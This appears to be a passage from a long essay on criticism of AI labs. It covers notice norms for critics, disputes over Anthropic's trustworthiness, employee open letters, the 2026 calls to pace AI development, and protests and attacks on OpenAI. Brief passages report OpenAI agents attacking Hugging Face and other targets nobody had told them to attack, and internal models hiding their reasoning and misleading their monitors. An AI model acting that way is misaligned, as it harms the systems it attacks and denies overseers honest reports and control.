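Kaufman's example of what goes wrong was a post about a $1.6 million grant by Founders Pledge, a charity that funds work on climate change. He thought it read like an exposé of corruption. Founders Pledge replied quickly, and he believed that if it hadn't, many readers would have reached a conclusion that even the post's author agreed was wrong. Another commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Run Posts By Orgs* thought the grant post only showed someone looking for information and failing to find it. Kaufman agreed with this as a literal reading, but expected many people to read the post differently. The commenter replied that the fault lay with readers who judge by tone and never check for a reply, and that critics should not have to bear the burden.

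Having to give notice can be a heavy burden on critics. A member of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, said nobody needed to check with Lightcone before criticising it. He worried most about people who fear retaliation, such as an employee of FTX before it collapsed, because someone that frightened may also be afraid to explain why she gave no notice. He thought a duty to contact the organisation first might raise by about 40 per cent the chance that some important criticisms would never appear, or would appear a year late. Kaufman then added an exception for critics who fear retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation. He had already conceded that delay alone would lose a few good posts, because having to wait a week had sometimes stopped him from writing at all.

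A commenter on the EA Forum later pointed out a weakness in exempting critics who would not publish if they had to send a draft first. Few will use the exemption, because saying they would not have bothered otherwise makes them look lazy. The same commenter preferred to clear up misunderstandings in public, since other readers may share them. Another worried that a critic who gives notice and publishes without changes may then be accused of ignoring the truth when she was told it.

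Kaufman's idea was more popular on the EA Forum, where an early reader recorded a score of 171 for his post, against 19 on LessWrong. The EA Forum's moderators now encourage critics to contact their targets before publishing a post, though not before writing a comment. They will contact the target for critics who would rather not, and they do not punish critics who give no notice. A later *Poll* on the forum covered criticism that could seriously damage an organisation's reputation if people read it without a reply, but not responses to something the organisation had recently published. Voters suggested notice periods of up to three weeks, to allow for staff on a two-week holiday. The person who ran the poll wanted a reasonably clear minimum, so that critics who met it would not have to defend their conduct as well as their argument.

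Critics can give an organisation notice without revealing who they are. In 2023, anonymous critics writing as Omega showed drafts to the two organisations they criticised. They thought Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris's organisation, had produced too little research for its funding and employed too few senior machine learning researchers. In a second post, they accused Conjecture, Leahy's company, of weak research and of overstating its achievements. Redwood sent corrections, and Conjecture's response appeared with the critique. Anonymity protects critics from retaliation only if the target cannot guess who they are, and guessing is easier in a field where people know each other's complaints. Anonymity also keeps readers from checking the critics' motives.

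Advance notice of criticism matters most for a small charity that would otherwise spend its weekend writing a reply. It matters much less for a large AI company, which can reply quickly and has more power to retaliate. The person who ran the poll would not have required notice for criticism of Anthropic executives, partly because Anthropic is not an effective altruist organisation and partly because he doubted the executives would ever come to the forum to defend themselves.

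### A broken commitment or a deception

On 28 November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI governance non-profits, published a long post on LessWrong arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy. His dozens of complaints included the company's changes to its responsible scaling policy. A friendly blogger had suggested calling Anthropic a wolf in sheep's clothing, but Samin chose the milder "untrustworthy" because he wanted the company's own staff to keep reading.

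Samin began by claiming that Anthropic's leaders had privately led investors and others to believe the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. It would build powerful models for safety research, but would release one only after a competitor had released something as good. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood this to be a commitment, and according to Samin, so did Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive. The writer Gwern got much the same impression from a long conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier.

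Some Anthropic employees had told Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, that this was never an explicit commitment, though it might have been the company's strategy for a while. Arnold listed six possible explanations: the listeners read too much into what Amodei said, he explained himself badly, he changed his mind, he chose vague words to reassure people without committing himself, he lied, or he was fooling himself. Arnold thought that even an honest misunderstanding was serious when someone was raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

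A careful critic could write that Amodei led several people to expect Anthropic to hold back its best models, and that the company later released a leading one without publicly explaining the change. The listeners' accounts and the release are good evidence for that. To call it a broken commitment, she would also need evidence that Amodei had made a promise and not just described a plan. To call it a deception, she would need to know what he intended in 2022. An internal plan from that year to overtake OpenAI would be strong evidence of deception, but the 2024 release fits all six of Arnold's explanations. A company can also mislead people about a decision that turns out well. One commenter thought it was probably good that the leaders had pushed the frontier, but that they had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour.

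Samin's complaint about departing employees was better documented. Anthropic had asked some of them to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that they had agreed to this. In July 2024, after OpenAI had abandoned similar contracts, Habryka disclosed that Anthropic used them too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company was removing the terms and that anyone who had signed was free to say so. He regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point". Habryka called this a straightforward lie, because the agreements he knew of plainly required secrecy. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, confirmed that his was very explicit.

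Nanda's account shows that at least one agreement was unambiguous, so McCandlish's apology was misleading about that agreement, though others may have been vague. To show that McCandlish lied, a critic would need evidence that he knew what the contracts said when he wrote his reply. A critic can object to the secrecy without that evidence. Anthropic restricted what former employees could tell the public and changed course only after someone exposed the restriction, which is a serious criticism of a company that asks people to trust it on safety.

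Samin's evidence about California's SB 1047 was more mixed. Anthropic's letters show that it opposed fines imposed before a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, a legal duty to write safety plans, and a new state agency to enforce the rules. By his count, legislators fully accepted five of its nine requests and partly accepted three, but the company still did not formally support the bill. He claimed that Anthropic had weakened the bill, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than its competitors only because its staff objected. He relied on unnamed sources for much of this. One reply called the first claim "complicated" and the other two false, on the grounds that the company had wanted a weaker bill that could pass. The letters are consistent with both accounts of the company's motives.

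Zac, a member of Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that he had a lot of non-public information that pointed in very different directions. He said several of the claims came from people he knew to have lied about the company. He also had conditions, set down in writing, under which he would resign in protest. A reader answered that without details Zac was asking everyone to defer to his judgment. The objection is fair, but readers also had to take Samin's unnamed sources on trust. Samin offered to keep anything Zac sent him confidential and to correct any errors.

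Samin corrected a quotation in which an Anthropic employee supposedly said in early 2023 that the company wanted to stay near the front but not lead. A reader pointed out that the words were Arnold's paraphrase, from memory, of what someone had told him. Samin first labelled the quotation an approximate recollection, then removed it after checking with Arnold, and apologised to readers. The investors' and Gwern's separate accounts still support the claim about the frontier.

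Richard Ngo objected to Samin's whole approach, which he thought was meant to lower trust in Anthropic rather than find out what was going on there. He learned little from the word "untrustworthy" unless Samin said whether he was comparing the company with other labs, companies in general or some other standard. Ngo also found it hard to tell what Samin knew from what he had inferred. For example, Samin had written that Anthropic was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Ngo replied that both companies sell products but could still differ greatly in how many staff and how much computing power and executive time they devote to it. He wanted a shorter list of well-supported claims, each naming a standard that Anthropic had broken. He disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, and admitted that standards like his make criticism harder to produce.

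Samin replied that a simple verdict on a complicated system can still be justified. He also objected to Ngo's speculation that Samin's being Russian might explain his suspicion of powerful institutions, and asked people to discuss the facts. Ngo had a good point about separating evidence from inference, but he weakened it by guessing at Samin's psychology. Another commenter suggested explanations for Anthropic's behaviour that assume neither a conspiracy nor innocence, such as self-serving mistakes, poor oversight and tasks that everyone in a big organisation forgot.

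A critic who suspects a problem can also ask the organisation for information. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board and is meant to keep the company to its mission. Samin suspected that the trust was weak, and said that directors it appointed might be unable to dismiss the chief executive, depending on an agreement that outsiders could not read. Another forum writer, also lacking information, asked Anthropic in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* to publish the trust's terms and say how they could change. Anthropic could answer that request without a debate about anyone's character, and readers could hold a refusal against the company.

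### Banning a harsh commenter

In 2025 Habryka banned Said Achmiz, one of LessWrong's most persistent critics, for three years, though not for attacking a lab. Habryka wrote in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to get Achmiz to comment differently, and that he was now giving up.

Habryka feared that LessWrong could become like LinkedIn, where people protect one another's reputations, so nobody says anything critical. He also feared it could become a community built on sneering, where people enjoy tearing things down and never say exactly what is wrong. He accepted that Achmiz protected LessWrong from the first outcome, but thought Achmiz was pushing it towards the second.

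In the typical exchange Habryka described, Achmiz asks a short question that makes the author look careless, and the author writes a long answer, which Achmiz calls inadequate. When someone asks what standard he is applying, Achmiz says he is only discussing the subject and is not judging anybody. Habryka guessed that an acceptable answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism, so authors can spend five hours answering questions that took a commenter one hour to ask. Achmiz believed that authors have a duty to answer such questions and that readers should assume an author who doesn't answer is ignorant. Moderators disagreed, but an author new to the site would not know that.

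Habryka also argued that moderators should punish veiled aggression more harshly than open insults because it is harder to catch. If an offender gains *G* from an offence and moderators catch him with probability *p*, a penalty *C* deters him only when

*p* × *C* > *G*

If an offence gains someone 10 and they have a one in ten chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be more than 100 to deter them. But the ambiguity that makes an offence hard to catch also makes it easy to see one where there is none, and harsher penalties make those mistakes worse.

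In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, a friend of Achmiz objected that Habryka had praised the principle that everyone owns their own judgment of other people and may discuss it openly, and then banned Achmiz for doing so. The friend wrote that "arguing is not a punishment", and complained that Habryka had shown Achmiz dismissing authors' answers without considering whether Achmiz was right. Authors could already block Achmiz from their own posts, which the friend thought was fairer. Habryka had tried to rely on that, but said Achmiz kept calling for public disapproval of authors who blocked him, even after a three-month limit on his comments.

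One of the disputed comments, by Achmiz, consisted of two quotations from the author Benjamin Hoffman and the word "Hm". In the first, Hoffman complained that schools teach skills unconnected to ordinary life. In the second, he praised the kind of skills people use in stories about time travel or Robinson Crusoe. The friend saw a sound objection, that fiction is a poor guide to teaching practical skills, while Habryka saw an accusation that Achmiz could deny having made. Achmiz could have avoided the ambiguity by stating the objection in a sentence, which would have given Hoffman something definite to answer.

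The two men also disagreed about whom harsh comments drive away. The friend had once cut a clever analogy from a post because Achmiz would not accept it, and thought the post became clearer. He believed that a site that forces people to improve their arguments will always feel unrewarding to some of them. Habryka worried about authors who conclude that everyone hates them and never post again. The friend has written more than 100 posts, so he is among those who stayed, while Habryka hears from those who complain. Neither counted how many authors left after arguing with Achmiz, or compared their work with that of the authors who stayed.

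The ban matters to critics of AI companies because Habryka drew from it the rule that people are partly responsible for what their comments repeatedly imply. Under that rule, a critic who keeps hinting that a lab is corrupt cannot defend herself by saying she was only asking questions. A plain accusation, such as Habryka's own charge that McCandlish had lied, is safer because the accused knows what to deny.

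### Where the parties agree

None of these people would give the criticised organisation a veto over publication. Kaufman told critics to refuse if an organisation kept asking for more time, and *Productive criticism*, an EA Forum guide to sharing drafts, warns that long delays can become unspoken vetoes. Even supporters of advance notice say a critic who fears retaliation need not give it.

They also expect a critic to correct factual mistakes where readers will see the correction, as Samin and Constantin both did. Ngo and Samin agreed that an objection should point to particular claims, though each thought the other had failed to do this. The accused should be able to reply in front of the same readers. Habryka gave Achmiz two weeks to answer questions beneath the announcement of his ban, and promised to add to the post any further statement Achmiz sent within ten days.

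## What lab employees and leaders have said in public

Lab employees usually know far more than forum writers about what is going wrong at a lab, but they also risk more by criticising it, including their jobs, their shares and their friendships at work. In their 2023 essay, Leahy and Gabe predicted that each leader, funder or "major employee" who spoke openly would make it easier for others to do so, and that coordination would follow. They defined a major employee as one of the first ten people hired, or someone responsible for more than a tenth of the staff. They also claimed that many lab leaders admitted in private that a saner world would stop AGI progress, but would not say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race.

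### Ten people and their thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in 1978 that explains how this could work. In his model, each person in a group has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will.

Suppose ten people at a lab all privately want it to slow down, but each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must say so first. If the thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, nobody speaks, because nobody will go first. If one of the 1s were a 0, that person would speak, followed by the colleague with a threshold of 1, then the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten had spoken. The average threshold would fall only from 4.6 to 4.5, so a survey of how nervous people felt would show almost no difference between the two groups.

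In general, let *F*(*n*) be the number of people whose threshold is *n* or lower. If *n* people have spoken, *F*(*n*) people are willing to speak next, and the process stops when

*F*(*n*) = *n*

In the silent group, *F*(0) = 0, so it never starts. After the change, *F*(0) = 1, *F*(1) = 2, and so on up to *F*(9) = 10.

A cascade can also stop after the first person. If ten employees have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the first speaks and nobody follows, so she looks eccentric. But if her colleagues count her as two people, perhaps because she is the chief scientist, the two with thresholds of 2 join her and everyone else eventually follows. This is roughly why Leahy and Alfour cared so much about leaders.

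The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view one does not hold because of social pressure. Others take the statement as sincere, so people who privately agree can all believe that they are alone. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody, including many who took part.

The model assumes that all ten people want the same thing. If six of them think the lab should carry on, those six have no hidden wish for a slowdown to reveal, however many colleagues speak out. A person's threshold may also depend on the statement. She might say "we may need to slow down" after three colleagues have said it, but "we should stop" only after three hundred have.

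### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

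Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it to and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. He may not have read them closely, but having signed them made his ignorance harder to excuse. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from their promise not to disparage the company unless the promise was mutual.

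The secrecy may have done more harm than the ban on criticism. Outsiders can discount a former employee's silence if they know she signed such a contract. Otherwise, they and her old colleagues will probably take it to mean that she saw nothing worth reporting. Anthropic used similar terms until Habryka disclosed them that July.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to give up agreements that prevent criticism about risks, to set up a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked labs not to retaliate against people who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and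 the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

### Speaking on the way out

Employees who resign can speak out without waiting for anyone else, because they have already given up the job. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. But a resignation leaves the lab with one fewer worried employee, and those who remain may decide that they would have to leave to speak candidly.

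Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 reached many more people. His posts appeared days before Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it may kill everyone before the decade is out (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*). In Kuran's terms, this was useful information because Coxon was reporting his colleagues' beliefs as well as his own. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, then publicly agreed about the danger, which gave Coxon's account some support.

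### The letter of July 2026

By then a far larger group had spoken out without resigning. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, and that it had 1,134 signatures on the first day. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they asked the American government to back international work on the technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

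The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, an outside analyst who welcomed the letter, said he didn't think anyone wanted to stop AI now. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought so many people signed because of this restraint. People could sign even if they doubted it was time to slow down, and they didn't have to accept any particular account of the danger.

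Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Andrew Trask compared the names on the website that evening with staff numbers from LinkedIn. He counted 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google DeepMind (1.9 per cent). These figures are rough. By comparison, no current OpenAI employee signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by name.

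The way organisers collected signatures probably helped. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, noted talk of a petition among lab staff that morning, and the letter came out in the afternoon with over 1,100 signatures already, so people who joined later didn't have to be seen speaking first. The request was also much easier on employers. The 2024 group had criticised how labs treat their staff, while the 2026 group asked a government for help that their companies also wanted. One of Mowshowitz's readers said employees' letters work best when they put pressure on their own management, and doubted that this one would change American policy. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said public signals like this are very useful because they give officials cover to act.

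Some signatories were much blunter in their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that surviving it would require a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want such a slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, in the near future. But another OpenAI signatory said he was not in favour of stopping, and the shared text did not show how much these signatories disagreed.

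Nate Soares called the letter progress but "a far cry from real candor". The signatories opened by saying that a much better future was possible but not guaranteed. Soares said nobody would accept that sentence from engineers who thought their bridge might well collapse. He would have preferred them to say that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have cost a lot of signatures. He is probably right, which suggests that many potential signatories were still reluctant to say "stop".

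### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter he had signed, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

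His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab lets independent evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The second and third, which would do the actual slowing, depended on other people.

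Amodei argued that the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 had made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Studying them for that purpose would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a reasonable answer for technical research, since a pause would also have delayed the models worth studying. It is less convincing for laws and treaties, which take years to negotiate and can be worked on without a dangerous model.

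Other chief executives replied within days. Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to accept embedded evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* He said labs don't need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition rules. Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed Amodei, though Nadella added that a handful of companies must not end up in control.

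President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Altman answered that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The American government later agreed with China on a hotline for AI incidents, and six companies signed a White House accord that Amodei says recommended steps similar to his first one. Some coordination followed the insiders' statements, mostly on inspection and communication, but no government or group of companies had agreed to limit the pace of development.

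### What insiders would say without their names

Mills's Axios report of 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), drew on more than two dozen sources. They said some internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought their companies should stop training new models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Several thought their executives were out of touch with the danger. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

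Four months earlier, over a thousand of these companies' employees had signed a request for the option of slowing down, but those who wanted training to stop were still talking to a reporter anonymously. This fits the idea that people have a separate threshold for each statement they might make in public. However, readers cannot tell how many of the sources wanted training to stop, or whether they stayed anonymous for another reason, such as having revealed confidential test results.

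Two days before the Axios report, Pachocki called for "common limits" across the industry, with progress beyond them to depend on how well labs understand their models' behaviour. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), which is hostile to the whole subject, quotes Altman calling this the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

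In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would let regulators block a lab from training or releasing a dangerous model. The proposal, detailed in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would also make a lab with a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Meanwhile, Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional staff into safety and security.

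### Pacing compared with stopping

The main public statements of 2026 called for less than the press release Leahy and Alfour had imagined, which demanded that all AGI progress stop.

| Speaker | What they wanted | Would training continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Leahy and Alfour's imagined signatories | An end to all AGI progress | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories, July | Tools for slowing down later | Yes, for now |
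| Amodei, September | Slower improvement, with outside evaluators | Yes |
| Pachocki, November | Common limits tied to understanding of the models | Yes, within the limits |
| Amodei, November | Waiting periods and power to block dangerous models | Yes, unless a regulator objects |
| Some of Axios's unnamed insiders, November | No new training | No |

"Pacing" is also a flexible word. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a given place. A delay of six weeks or thirty years would meet this definition, so politicians who welcome pacing may be agreeing to very different things.

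In November, Amodei publicly called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, because its benefits are great and because he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. If he means this, he is not one of the leaders whom Leahy and Alfour accused of privately wanting a halt, though they can still argue that he is wrong.

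Amodei's point about authoritarian states counts only against a pause that leaves them out. Mowshowitz noticed this gap, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone, a question he credited to Scott Alexander. A yes would come close to the statement that Leahy and Alfour wanted, while a no would show that Amodei's other two reasons are enough for him without China. Amodei's company had been more open to the idea in June, when it suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause development.

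### The charge of self-interest

Many critics thought the leaders were acting out of self-interest. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of using fear to win regulations that would suit the company. Albergotti (2025), who had spent years judging what companies say, disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and thought Clark and Amodei weren't faking. In 2026, according to The Indian Express, Sacks told the labs that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to create it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the proposed coordination a cartel. Shortly before Amodei's first essay, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that labs stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products.

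Critics of Anthropic's June proposal could point to its timing, since the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier (Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but thought this was a reason to trust Amodei with less power, since an industry racing for investors' money should not police itself.

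Amodei had earlier called it an "outrageous lie" that he wanted to control the whole industry. In November he replied more fully that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which is why he wanted binding law. He also said Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That answers Karpf on the principle, though Amodei would still have a large influence on how the law was written.

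It is hard to see a lab's motive for a proposal, but easier to estimate what the lab would gain or lose from it. A market leader would gain from rules that keep every company in its current position, and from permission to coordinate with its rivals. It gains much less from outside evaluators who can publish unflattering findings, or from delaying its own next model while competitors continue. Outside evaluation and a unilateral delay are therefore better evidence of sincerity, provided that they are real. Mowshowitz wrote in December that the labs were letting evaluators in but had not given them the full access of an employee. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, complained that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training schedule, so nobody could confirm the delay.

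The same blogger, however, believed that Anthropic had delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to the business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*.

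### What changed their minds

OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The employees' letter followed a week later, and Fortune (2026) reported that the wave of rogue AI incidents had prompted it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for a change of policy. This is strong evidence that it mattered, since people rarely volunteer an embarrassing event in their own industry to explain such a change.

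But the change had started earlier. Anthropic's June proposal came about seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure (see Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). By 16 July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published similar ideas about regulation, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). One commentator who knows people at the labs thought attitudes had begun to shift in June, as internal tests showed models becoming more capable and persistent. The letter is about automated research and does not mention hacking. Growing capabilities therefore explain the start of the shift better than the breach does, though the breach may have persuaded people who were hesitating.

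Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's staff, even though the agents were OpenAI's. This also suggests that shock at the breach was not the main cause. Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about these risks, and several of its founders signed, so the difference probably reflects what employees already believed and what their leaders made it safe to say. OpenAI's staff may also have felt less free to sign just after an embarrassing incident.

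There is less evidence that blunt critics had influence. Coxon resigned before Amodei's essay came out, but Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei never names him, and Amodei had probably started the essay, which is 3,800 words long and includes a detailed plan, before Coxon left. Coxon may have affected the essay's reception more than its contents. Soares and Yudkowsky had spent years making the case for stopping, and some of the people who signed in July must have read them. None of the signatories Mowshowitz quoted credited them, but people who change their minds slowly often cannot say who persuaded them.

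Patient work inside the labs explains the form of the letter better than it explains the worry behind it. Somebody had to choose a request that over a thousand employees and two companies could support, and find people willing to sign before many others had. Some people in the industry told Fortune that the labs' later training pauses were a direct result of the letter. That cannot fully explain what happened at OpenAI, because Altman attributed a pause there to the breach. The organisers could resolve some of the uncertainty by publishing the date of their first draft and daily signature counts, which would show whether most people signed before 21 July, too early for the breach to have prompted them.

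## Protest, violence and experiments on how audiences respond

Campaigners outside the AI labs can't sign a staff letter or resign in public as employees can, and some of them protest instead. They disagree about how far protests should go, and their critics think warnings of extinction have already pushed a few people towards violence.

### Rallies, blockades and hunger strikes

PauseAI keeps its protests lawful and rather tame. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, describes protesters who stand in one place, perhaps give a speech, and don't stop anyone from getting to work. The group counts property damage as violence and forbids volunteers to trespass or chain themselves to doors. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Holly Elmore, who runs a separate organisation, PauseAI US, said PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid any association with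 extreme views.

On 30 June 2025, in one of PauseAI's larger protests, about 60 people held a mock trial of Google outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to report publicly on what their most capable models could do and what risks they posed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety report on the model until weeks later, and critics found the report thin. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, making the same accusation. Google said it was keeping its commitments. A passer-by could follow the complaint without an opinion about superintelligence, because Google had published both the promise and the date of the report.

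Elmore says she expelled Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner from PauseAI because they favoured civil disobedience, meaning peaceful protest that breaks the law. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, modelled on climate groups such as Just Stop Oil. Its members blocked the road outside OpenAI's San Francisco office that September and the entrance twice that autumn. In February 2025 the police cut a chain off the front doors and arrested three members. Four members went before a jury in October, and in November someone from their defence team walked on stage during a public interview with Sam Altman and handed him a subpoena. Stop AI said it wanted the jury to hear about the threat of extinction.

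In September 2025 Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who had worked on AI safety, began another outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons. He had asked Demis Hassabis only to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing more advanced models if the other leading labs did the same. This was a drastic tactic for a fairly modest demand, since DeepMind would have had to stop only if its competitors also agreed to. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

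### Threats and attacks

Kirchner had often said he was committed to nonviolence. In mid-November 2025 he quarrelled with other members of Stop AI over the wording of a message for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, the group's new leader, wanted to sound more hopeful than Kirchner did. Hall says Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. The next day, by Hall's account, Kirchner apologised but said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

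Stop AI expelled Kirchner and told the police that it was worried about what he might do. On 21 November its members found his home unlocked and empty and warned the labs. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told staff to remove their badges when they left, according to a *Wired* passage quoted in the EA Forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people there. He was still missing the following April. Nobody had reported an attack by him, and his intentions remain unknown.

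Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and local prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Federal prosecutors allege in their complaint that he travelled to California to kill Altman (summarised in HSToday, *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty.

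If the prosecutors are right, he was motivated by a belief that AI would end humanity. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* describes a three-part document that police say he was carrying. In the first part he called for killing AI chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. The second was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman. Earlier that year he had published six long essays online, including "A Eulogy for Man", which The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) excerpts.

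His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's report on a July hearing, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A psychotic person can still take his reasons from what he has been reading, so illness doesn't rule out an ideological motive. The police also considered whether he had help. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

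Other incidents that spring had different causes, or unknown ones:

- **Indianapolis, 7 April.** Someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".
- **Altman's street, 12 April.** The police arrested two people after someone in a car appeared to fire at Altman's house. Some commentators immediately counted this as a second attack on him, but OpenAI said it had nothing to do with him.
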